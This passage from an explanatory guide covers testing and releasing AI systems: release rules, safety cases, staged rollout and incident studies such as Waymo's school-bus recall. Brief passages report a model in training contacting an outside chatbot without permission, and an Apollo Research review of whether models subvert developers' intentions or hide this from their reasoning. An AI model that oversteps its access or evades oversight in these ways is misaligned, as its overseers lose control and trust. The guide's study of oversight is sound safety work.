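One wrong refund in 15,000 conversations raises the 95% upper limit from ten wrong refunds a month to about 16, and the owner accepts at most ten. Without the first rule, a manager who sees that one wrong refund will be tempted to call it a fluke.

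The rule can also reject an assistant that meets the owner's requirement. An assistant that fails once in 10,000 conversations, half as often as the owner allows, has only a 22% chance of completing 15,000 tests without a failure. To have an 80% chance of passing, it would need to fail only about once in 67,000 conversations. The team should know this before it sets the launch date, because the pressure to relax the rule will be greatest when a decent assistant has just failed.

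*Warnings from people* need their own rule. The shop could let any reviewer hold the launch for two working days while the team turns the concern into a test. In the trial, two reviewers reported that the assistant gave in to customers who kept insisting. The team could run 100 conversations with insistent customers for about $10. If the assistant gives in 3% of the time, there is a 95% chance that it will do so in at least one of them. OpenAI's testers could have written a few hundred messages expressing doubtful beliefs or rash plans and counted how often each version encouraged them. If nobody can devise a test in time, the product manager has to answer the concern in writing or keep the launch on hold.

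Every release leaves some risk, and a named person should accept it. A useful entry might read: "Account thieves may be able to fool the assistant. We have not tested for this. The owner accepts this risk until March 1, or until the first confirmed case." The person who accepts a risk should be able to bear the consequences and should not be someone whose deadline depends on the launch. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for the most capable models, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI is now rewriting its safety rules.

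When the shop has little evidence about how the assistant handles one use, it can release the assistant without that use. French makes up 2% of conversations, so a random sample of 15,000 contains about 300 in French. If all 300 go well, the upper limit on the failure rate in French is 1%. That is ten failures in the 1,000 French conversations a month, which could use up the owner's whole allowance. The English results are some evidence about French, because the model and the payment software are the same, but nobody has measured how much carries over. The shop can have staff handle French conversations at first, at little cost.

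### A safety case for the refund assistant

Developers still have to use the test results to decide whether to release the system. They can base the decision on a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Engineers developed the idea after disasters such as the 1957 fire at the Windscale nuclear reactor in Britain.

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) uses the example of an insulin pump. The top claim is that the pump is "adequately safe for routine use", and the writer of the safety case has to specify which pump, what counts as routine, and how safe is adequate. The argument is that the pump is safe if the risk from each known hazard is as low as reasonably practicable. This produces three smaller claims, about low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection. The writer keeps dividing claims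 until evidence can support each one directly. The argument also relies on the assumption that the list of hazards is complete.

The argument connecting the evidence to the claim is the part people most often leave out. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises a published example for AI that puts evidence directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack. Readers have to guess why the evidence is supposed to be enough.

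The shop's top claim could be that the assistant will make at most ten wrong refunds a month, none above $200, while handling every conversation in English or Spanish.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| No order gets more than $200 without approval | The payment service blocks it, whatever the assistant does | Contract tests, repeated on a small live order | Nobody raises the cap without telling the team |
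| No order gets the same refund twice | The assistant reads the payment service's records, which update at once | A live test refund, and fault tests with lost confirmations | Those records stay available at busy times |
| Customers who behave as they do now get at most ten wrong refunds a month | A higher rate would very probably have shown up in testing | 15,000 random conversations with no wrong refund | The tests resemble real use, and the grader catches every wrong refund |
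| Instant refunds will not attract many successful cheats | The payment software checks delivery dates and approvals itself | 300 adversarial conversations since the last repair, with no wrongful refund | **Weakest link:** few customers will try to cheat, and they will use the approaches that the testers used |

The last row is the weakest because nobody knows how many customers will try to cheat. Suppose 5% of conversations, or 2,500 a month, are attempts. If the 300 adversarial conversations count as independent tests, the upper limit on the success rate is 1%, so up to 25 attempts a month could succeed. The row above already uses the whole allowance of ten, so the total could be 35. Both limits are unlikely to be reached in the same month, but even with every test passed, the case does not support a full launch.

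The evidence does support a smaller release. If the assistant handles a random tenth of conversations, the same calculation gives one wrong refund from ordinary use and 2.5 from cheating. Even if cheats succeeded at three times the rate estimated from the tests, the total would be 8.5.

### Confirmation bias

People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Hawkins lists this among the main criticisms of safety cases made by Nancy Leveson, the engineer who developed STPA. She also objects that companies often treat the safety case as paperwork and write it after finishing the design, when it can no longer change the design much. The best-known example is the safety case for the British military's Nimrod aircraft, one of which was lost in Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review called the case "virtually worthless as a safety tool",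 but concluded that a careful one would have saved the aircraft.

Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, says researchers have shown that writing a safety case free of confirmation bias is "extremely difficult, or even impossible". Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases themselves, find the objection credible but reject the claim that developers only ever write the case at the end.

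The bias also occurs without a safety case, as when OpenAI gave favourable numbers too much weight in April 2025. A written case at least gives a sceptic something specific to challenge, provided that somebody has that job. Hawkins proposes stopping after each level of the argument to look for two kinds of challenge. A rebuttal is evidence that the claim is false, such as a wrongful refund in last week's trial. An undercutting challenge shows that the evidence does not support the claim, even if the claim may be true. For example, the fraud staff listed ten ways to cheat and the testers tried six, so 300 clean conversations are little evidence about the other four. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) offers a checklist for the same purpose, which writers can use to check whether they have looked for evidence against their claim and whether any step relies on the conclusion.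 The shop could give the job of challenging its case to the fraud lead, who has no launch date to meet.

Feakins and colleagues argue that existing safety cases for advanced AI are prone to this problem, because most justify releasing a finished model by saying that tests found nothing wrong. An aircraft maker also has to show how its design decisions reduced the risk. The first two rows of the shop's case meet this standard better than the others, because they rely on how the payment system works. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects that safety cases harm developers' reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a good case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. That describes how people ought to use safety cases, so it answers Greenblatt only if companies actually use them that way.

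OpenAI has begun to adopt safety cases. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any major run of reinforcement learning. This partly answers the complaint about finished models, because developers can still change the model during training. But OpenAI does not yet claim to have full safety cases, which it calls an "aspirational north star".

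OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out the stages at which such evidence would count: research, use by staff, and release to the public. Before each move between stages, a review has to assess both the model and its safeguards, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). If the evidence falls short, OpenAI can stop training or withhold the model. It also limits some cybersecurity and biology tools to users it has vetted.

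Outside assessors could reduce the bias further. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an agreement for a team from Apollo Research to spend four months inside OpenAI. The team will examine whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers' intentions, whether tests can elicit this behaviour, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. The answers depend on one another. For example, finding no attempts during internal use is much weaker evidence if the models' reasoning would not reveal them. Apollo may publish unfavourable findings, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential supporting evidence.

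### Staged release

A staged release gives a new version to a small share of users first. It is the last test before everyone gets the system, and it needs a size, a duration, a stopping rule and a way to restore the previous version.

The safety case suggests limiting the release to a tenth of conversations, or 5,000 a month. The shop should pick customers at random and keep each with the same assistant, because a customer who is refused today may try again tomorrow. A month gives people time to share any tricks they find. Customers seldom report overpayments, so a program has to compare each payment with the order and carrier records every day, and staff have to read the cases it can't settle.

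If the assistant just meets the owner's limit of one wrong refund in 5,000 conversations, the shop should expect one wrong refund during the month. The table shows how different stopping rules would work for this assistant and for one that fails five times as often.

| Stop after | Chance of stopping the acceptable assistant | Chance of stopping the bad one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 wrong refund | 63% | 99% |
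| 3 wrong refunds | 8% | 88% |
| 5 wrong refunds | 0.4% | 56% |

Stopping after three seems a reasonable compromise, but a single refund above $200 should stop the release, because the cap was supposed to make that impossible.

A month without failures does not prove that the assistant meets the limit at full volume, since even 5,000 conversations without a failure only rule out a rate above about 30 failures a month. But the month does show what share of customers try to cheat, which the safety case was missing. If that share is 1% instead of 5%, the worst case at full volume falls from 35 wrong refunds a month to 15. The shop could then let the assistant handle half of all conversations, but not yet all of them.

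The GPT-4o update shows the limits of this method. OpenAI first tested the update on a small group, but its measures could not reveal the fault. It then began the full rollout on a Thursday and finished on Friday, so the update was already available to everyone during the two days of monitoring that followed. By Sunday the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night, which reduced much of the harm, and on Monday began a full rollback that took about 24 hours.

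The people on duty also need permission to act. 日本時事新聞 reports that an OpenAI model in training sent questions to an outside chatbot in September 2026. It says that monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI did not stop the job for two and a half hours. OpenAI now has a system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but this helps only if somebody gives the order promptly. At the shop, whoever is on duty should be able to switch off the assistant without calling a meeting.

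The shop should test the off switch before launch, including on a conversation that is halfway through a refund. It also has to keep enough staff to take over. If the assistant is handling a tenth of conversations, switching it off returns about 170 a day to staff. At full volume it returns almost 1,700, and by then the shop may have moved those staff to other work. The shop probably won't recover refunds already paid, which is the main reason to start small.

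### What outside rules require

Article 9 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to test high-risk systems before release against metrics and thresholds they set beforehand. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, education and credit scoring.

An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect in July 2026 and postponed this duty. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the new timetable covers sections 1 to 3 of the act's Chapter III, which include Article 9. The date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The new date is 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

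A refund assistant is probably not high-risk, because Annex III does not list ordinary customer service. If the shop serves customers in the EU, though, it has to make sure they know they are dealing with an AI system. That duty has applied since 2 August 2026.

In the US, NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary. It recommends testing a system in conditions similar to those it will be used in, deciding explicitly whether to go ahead, and documenting the remaining risks. Neither the framework nor Article 9 sets an acceptable failure rate for a refund assistant, so the shop's owner still has to choose one.

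## Evidence on which practices prevent failures

Suppose the refund shop starts holding HAZOP sessions in June. It found 30 wrong refunds among 50,000 conversations in May, and it finds 20 among 25,000 in July. The count has fallen by a third, but the rate has risen from 0.6 to 0.8 per thousand conversations. If the shop has also started using a program that compares every payment with the order records, the rate may have risen only because the shop now catches wrong refunds that it used to miss.

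The sessions might also uncover 40 faults in the assistant's design, but that wouldn't show that they prevent failures, because customers might never have run into any of those faults. To measure prevention, the shop has to count wrong refunds per conversation the same way before and after the sessions, then compare the change with that of a similar assistant whose team held no sessions. Otherwise, the shop could credit the sessions with an improvement that came from a better language model.

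Evidence from before-and-after comparisons builds up slowly. If a practice cuts a shop's wrong refunds from ten a month to five, the shop needs about five months of data before the change and five months after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few AI teams go ten months without making other changes that could also affect the number of wrong refunds.

### Data collected for another purpose

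Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that people often compare systems using data collected for monitoring or legal compliance, which were not designed for that purpose. Their main example is automated driving. California had companies report their test mileage and each disengagement, when the automated system stops driving and a person takes over. A company could lower its disengagement rate by testing on easier roads. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) collects crash reports without matching them to mileage, so a safer fleet can report more crashes just because it is larger.

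Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract", which spells out, before anyone interprets the data, what a claim depends on. Under the shop's contract, a refund could count as wrong if it exceeds what the order and carrier records support, the denominator could be the number of conversations in which a customer asks for a refund, and an accountant from outside the team could do the counting. The company running a system usually has the best data about it but also an interest in the result. The shop should settle all this before launch because it can't log old conversations later. Lin and colleagues argue for such contracts but do not test one.

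### Yuan's study of catastrophic failures

Researchers can also work backwards from failures to the tests that would have caught them. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) does this for ordinary software, using a random sample of 198 serious failures that users had reported in five programs for storing and processing data on many computers. Forty-eight of the failures were catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost access or data.

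In 92% of the catastrophic failures, the software detected a minor error and then handled it wrongly. In one case, a developer had written little more than "TODO" in the code for a rare restart, which took down a cluster of 4,000 machines. Yuan and colleagues judged that simple tests of the error-handling code could have detected the faults behind 58% of the catastrophic failures. In 35% of the catastrophic failures, a reviewer or a simple program could have spotted the mistake without understanding the system. In the remaining 23%, a test that ran every line of the error-handling code would have exposed the fault.

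This evidence is stronger than a collection of memorable disasters because the study sampled failures at random and included some that weren't catastrophic for comparison. Wrong error handling played a part in 92% of the catastrophic failures but only 25% of the others. However, 21 of the 48 catastrophic failures came from one database, HBase. The researchers also could not see the errors that software had handled correctly, so the 92% doesn't show how often error handling fails.

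The shop's fault test applies the same idea to an agent by withholding the payment service's confirmation. One run was enough to expose many of the faults in Yuan's sample, but a test of an agent needs several runs.

### What goes wrong in AI services

Recent studies have sorted incidents in AI services by cause. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) and *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) examined incidents at Microsoft. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) examined systems that combine several AI components, such as a search tool and a language model.

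| Study | Sample | Causes |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Severe incidents from 2020 to 2024; Microsoft withholds the number | Infrastructure 27%, configuration 25%, code bugs 22%, customers' usage 14%, operators' errors 13% |
| Ranganathan and colleagues | 156 severe incidents from April to June 2025 | Software that runs the model 60%, infrastructure 20%, model configuration 16%, operations 4% |
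| Paul and Nandy | 97 incidents from open-source projects and 53 from companies | Retrieving information 25%, generating output 21%, tools 19%, coordinating steps 19%, passing data between components 16% |

The categories differ too much to average, but most of these incidents began in the software and machines around the model. This supports spending time on contract tests and configuration checks. Model mistakes may be more common than these counts suggest, because companies record outages more reliably than wrong answers. In the study by Chen and colleagues, people reported 38% of the generative-AI incidents before any automatic monitor did, compared with 14% for other cloud services.

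Paul and Nandy classed 51% of their incidents as silent, meaning the system kept producing wrong output while every health check passed. Teams took an average of 4.2 days to detect silent failures and 12 minutes to detect crashes. In 4.2 days, the refund assistant would handle about 7,000 conversations.

There is much less evidence that remedies worked. Ranganathan and colleagues report that timeouts fell from 2.72% to 0.47% of one customer's requests after Microsoft changed how it handled long-running connections. Both figures are rates for the same error, but they cover one selected customer for two months, with no comparison group, and Microsoft made the change after release.

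Paul and Nandy tested their remedies by injecting faults into a six-part test system. Checks on each part's output caught 73% of silent failures. The researchers designed both the faults and the remedies, so the figure may be lower for unanticipated faults. Their explanation of one incident is also doubtful. They blame a failed equality check on 0.85 turning into 0.85000000000000001, but Python and TypeScript normally store those as the same number.

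### Incidents involving agents

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) lists 487 publicly reported events and records actual harm in 81 (24%) of the 336 cases in which a generative AI agent had acted. That percentage is a poor measure of how often agents do harm, because the registry doesn't include uneventful tasks and seldom includes harmless mistakes.

The registry is more useful for finding gaps in tests. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 attacks on agents. The attacks covered only three of the registry's twelve surfaces, its categories for where an agent is exposed to trouble. InjecAgent also has no tests for the registry's 92 safety failures that involved no attacker.

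Public records also miss many incidents. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of 695 incidents, checked the overlap between two databases. One had 20 incidents with "agent" in the title and the other had 16, but only six appeared in both. The method ecologists use to estimate animal populations from such overlaps gives a total of about 53 incidents (20 × 16 / 6), of which the databases together contain 30. The true total is probably higher, because both databases tend to include the most publicized incidents.

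### The Epic sepsis model

Epic, a supplier of hospital record systems, developed a model to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes how outside researchers tested the model in 2021 on 38,455 hospital stays. It had passed internal benchmarks, but in this test its AUC was 0.63, where guessing gives 0.50. It raised alerts in 18% of stays and caught 33% of sepsis cases, while alerts in a random 18% of stays would have caught about 18%. Epic revised the model in 2022 and 2023, so these figures describe an old version.

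A hospital that gets such a result can refit the model to its own data. The AUC of another medical model, which predicts severe bleeding after childbirth, fell to 0.60 when researchers tested it on 87,662 deliveries from outside its original data. Refitting it to local data raised the AUC to 0.75. This is good evidence that local testing and refitting can improve predictions, though it doesn't show that fewer women came to harm.

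RISED is a set of tests to run before release, most of which return pass, fail or inconclusive. They check whether predictions change when a hospital records the same facts differently, whether the model works equally well for different groups, and how many decisions change when staff move the alert threshold. Others cover speed and the consistency of explanations. A comparison of predictions with patients' actual needs is for information only and can't cause a model to fail.

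Bellibatlu and colleagues tested RISED on seven health datasets, one of them synthetic. On 99,492 records from US hospitals, a diabetes model's predictions hardly changed with differences in how the data were recorded. But its AUC differed by 0.26 between patient groups, and changing the decision threshold altered up to 49% of decisions. A large enough threshold change will alter many decisions for any model, so a hospital should test the range of thresholds it would use in practice.

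These results show that RISED finds weaknesses that an average score does not show. The researchers did not follow patients to see whether using RISED prevented harm, and their tests on seven datasets did not include Epic's model. That model's problem was a low AUC on new patients, which an ordinary accuracy test at each hospital could have revealed.

### Waymo's school-bus recall

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights. In autumn 2025, some cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, stopped for such buses but drove on too early. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributes this to an interaction between two parts of the software. An older feature kept the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. An August release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, and with the new predictions,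 a stopped car sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way.

Waymo's monitoring found the first known case on September 22. The company installed a fix on all 3,067 affected cars between November 5 and 17 and filed the recall in December. It knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars illegally passing school buses*, Waymo said the November updates had made its cars better than human drivers at not illegally passing school buses.

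Waymo's fix addressed one cause of the failures, but a remote worker's mistake later led to another failure. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus that was loading students and prompted a remote worker to say whether the bus had active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by US accident investigators at the NTSB. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

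In November 2026, NHTSA began investigating whether the fix was adequate. It said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). That doesn't settle whether the fix helped, because the period after the fix was much longer than the period before. If there were 20 incidents in the two months before the fix and 30 in the ten months after, 60% would have happened after it, even though the monthly number fell from ten to three. NHTSA has withheld the total, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). A proper comparison would also need the number of times the cars met a stopped school bus.

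*La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026. This is encouraging, but a citation requires somebody to report the car, and the first known incident didn't lead to one. The period also includes the summer holidays.

Waymo's overall crash record looks much better. The company says its cars have 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. The accuracy of these figures depends on how well Waymo matched the roads and conditions in its comparisons. NHTSA is investigating a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo car struck and injured a child near a school. Even an excellent crash record can't show that the cars behave properly around school buses, because passing a bus without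 hitting anyone doesn't count as a crash.

### Judging failures in hindsight

Now that the school-bus failures are known, it is easy to name a test that Waymo should have run before the August release. Criticizing Waymo for this is partly fair, because stopping for school buses is a well-known legal duty and Waymo had designed a feature with these buses in mind. But the fault appeared only in certain circumstances, so a few simulated stops might not have revealed it. Waymo also had to divide its testing among many other situations that, in the end, caused no trouble.

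The 58% in Yuan's study has a similar weakness, because the researchers already knew where each fault was. A fairer test would give engineers the code from before the failure, mixed with code that never failed, and see what they found in a fixed time. Yuan and colleagues did a partial version of this by writing a program that searches for the simplest mistakes and running it on nine systems. It found 121 new bugs and 379 bad practices, and developers had fixed or confirmed 143 of these 500 when the paper appeared. The mistakes could therefore be recognised in advance, but the study doesn't show that the nine systems failed less often afterwards.

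In Wu's audit of a personal-assistant agent, 12 of 15 incidents got past the existing checks because nobody had thought to check for that kind of problem. Wu found no repeats of a failure once its lesson had become an automatic search of the whole codebase, but some failures recurred when the lesson had led only to a single repair. The study covered eight weeks of incidents in one system, so some repeats may not have happened yet.

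### The cost of more testing

Suppose the refund assistant saves the shop $1 of staff time per conversation, or $50,000 a month. Another month of testing would cut wrong refunds, which average $50 each, from 50 to 10 a month. That would save the shop $2,000 a month, so it would take 25 months to recover the $50,000 lost to the delay. A small release with close monitoring makes more sense, provided that the worst possible failure would also cost little.

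Delaying a system that makes people safer can lead to injuries as well as cost money. Waymo claims its cars have 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and according to NHTSA they drove about two million miles a week in late 2025. If human drivers had four injury crashes per million miles, a rate invented for this example, people driving those miles themselves would have about six more injury crashes a week. Even if Waymo's claim is only roughly right, delay would lead to more injuries.

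A narrow restriction gives up less of the benefit. In 2026, Waymo limited freeway driving while it worked on a fix for cars that could enter closed construction zones, according to NHTSA. Austin's school district, after documenting 19 school-bus incidents, had similarly asked Waymo to stop driving while students were being picked up and dropped off, according to a letter from Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office. The January incident happened at 7:55 a.m., so the cars were still on the road at pick-up time after the fix.

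Fixing faults after release can also be slow. In May 2025, a quarter of the severe incidents that Ranganathan and colleagues studied lasted longer than about 49 hours.

### The practices compared

For most practices, the best evidence shows only that they find faults or risks. Evidence that users later encountered fewer failures is rare and usually comes from a single system or company.

| Practice | Failures it addresses | Evidence | Main blind spot |
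|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption registers | False beliefs about users, data or other software | Logical argument, accident cases and interviews | Assumptions nobody thinks of |
| FMEA, HAZOP and STPA | Unsafe steps and interactions | Use in other industries | Anything missing from the team's description of the system |
| Premortems | Risks that people keep to themselves | Experiments in which teams found more risks | Teams may not act on the list |
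| Data checks | Missing, invalid or shifted data | Google's report of errors caught early, without a comparison group | Wrong values that look normal |
| Contract and fault tests | Changed or broken tools | Yuan and colleagues' past failures, and fault-injection experiments | Faults nobody injects |
| Operating conditions and combination tests | Untested conditions and pairs | Past failures in ordinary software, and small experiments on models | Conditions missing from the list |
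| Local validation | Differences between the original data and a new site | Measured drops in accuracy, and one recovery after refitting | Later changes at the site |
| Slices and stress tests | Failures hidden by an average | Measured gaps in medical and image models | Properties nobody recorded |
| Edge-case tests | Failures at limits and in unusual requests | A small experiment in which CheckList users found more bugs | Wrong expected answers |
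| Adversarial testing | Deliberate abuse, and misconduct under temptation | Failures found, and some repairs that carried over to new tests | Approaches nobody tries |
| Random tests | A failure rate above the limit | Mathematics, if the tests are independent and match real use | Very rare failures |
| Deployment simulation | Changes in behaviour between versions | One developer's forecasts, better on large changes than overall | Rare failures and users' reactions |
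| Regression tests | Repeats of known failures | Wu's study of one system | New kinds of failure |
| Release gates and safety cases | Warnings that managers overrule | Case histories, such as the GPT-4o update | People who relax the rules or look only for good news |
| Staged release | Failures that appear only with real users | Calculation and case histories | Harm that the monitoring does not measure |
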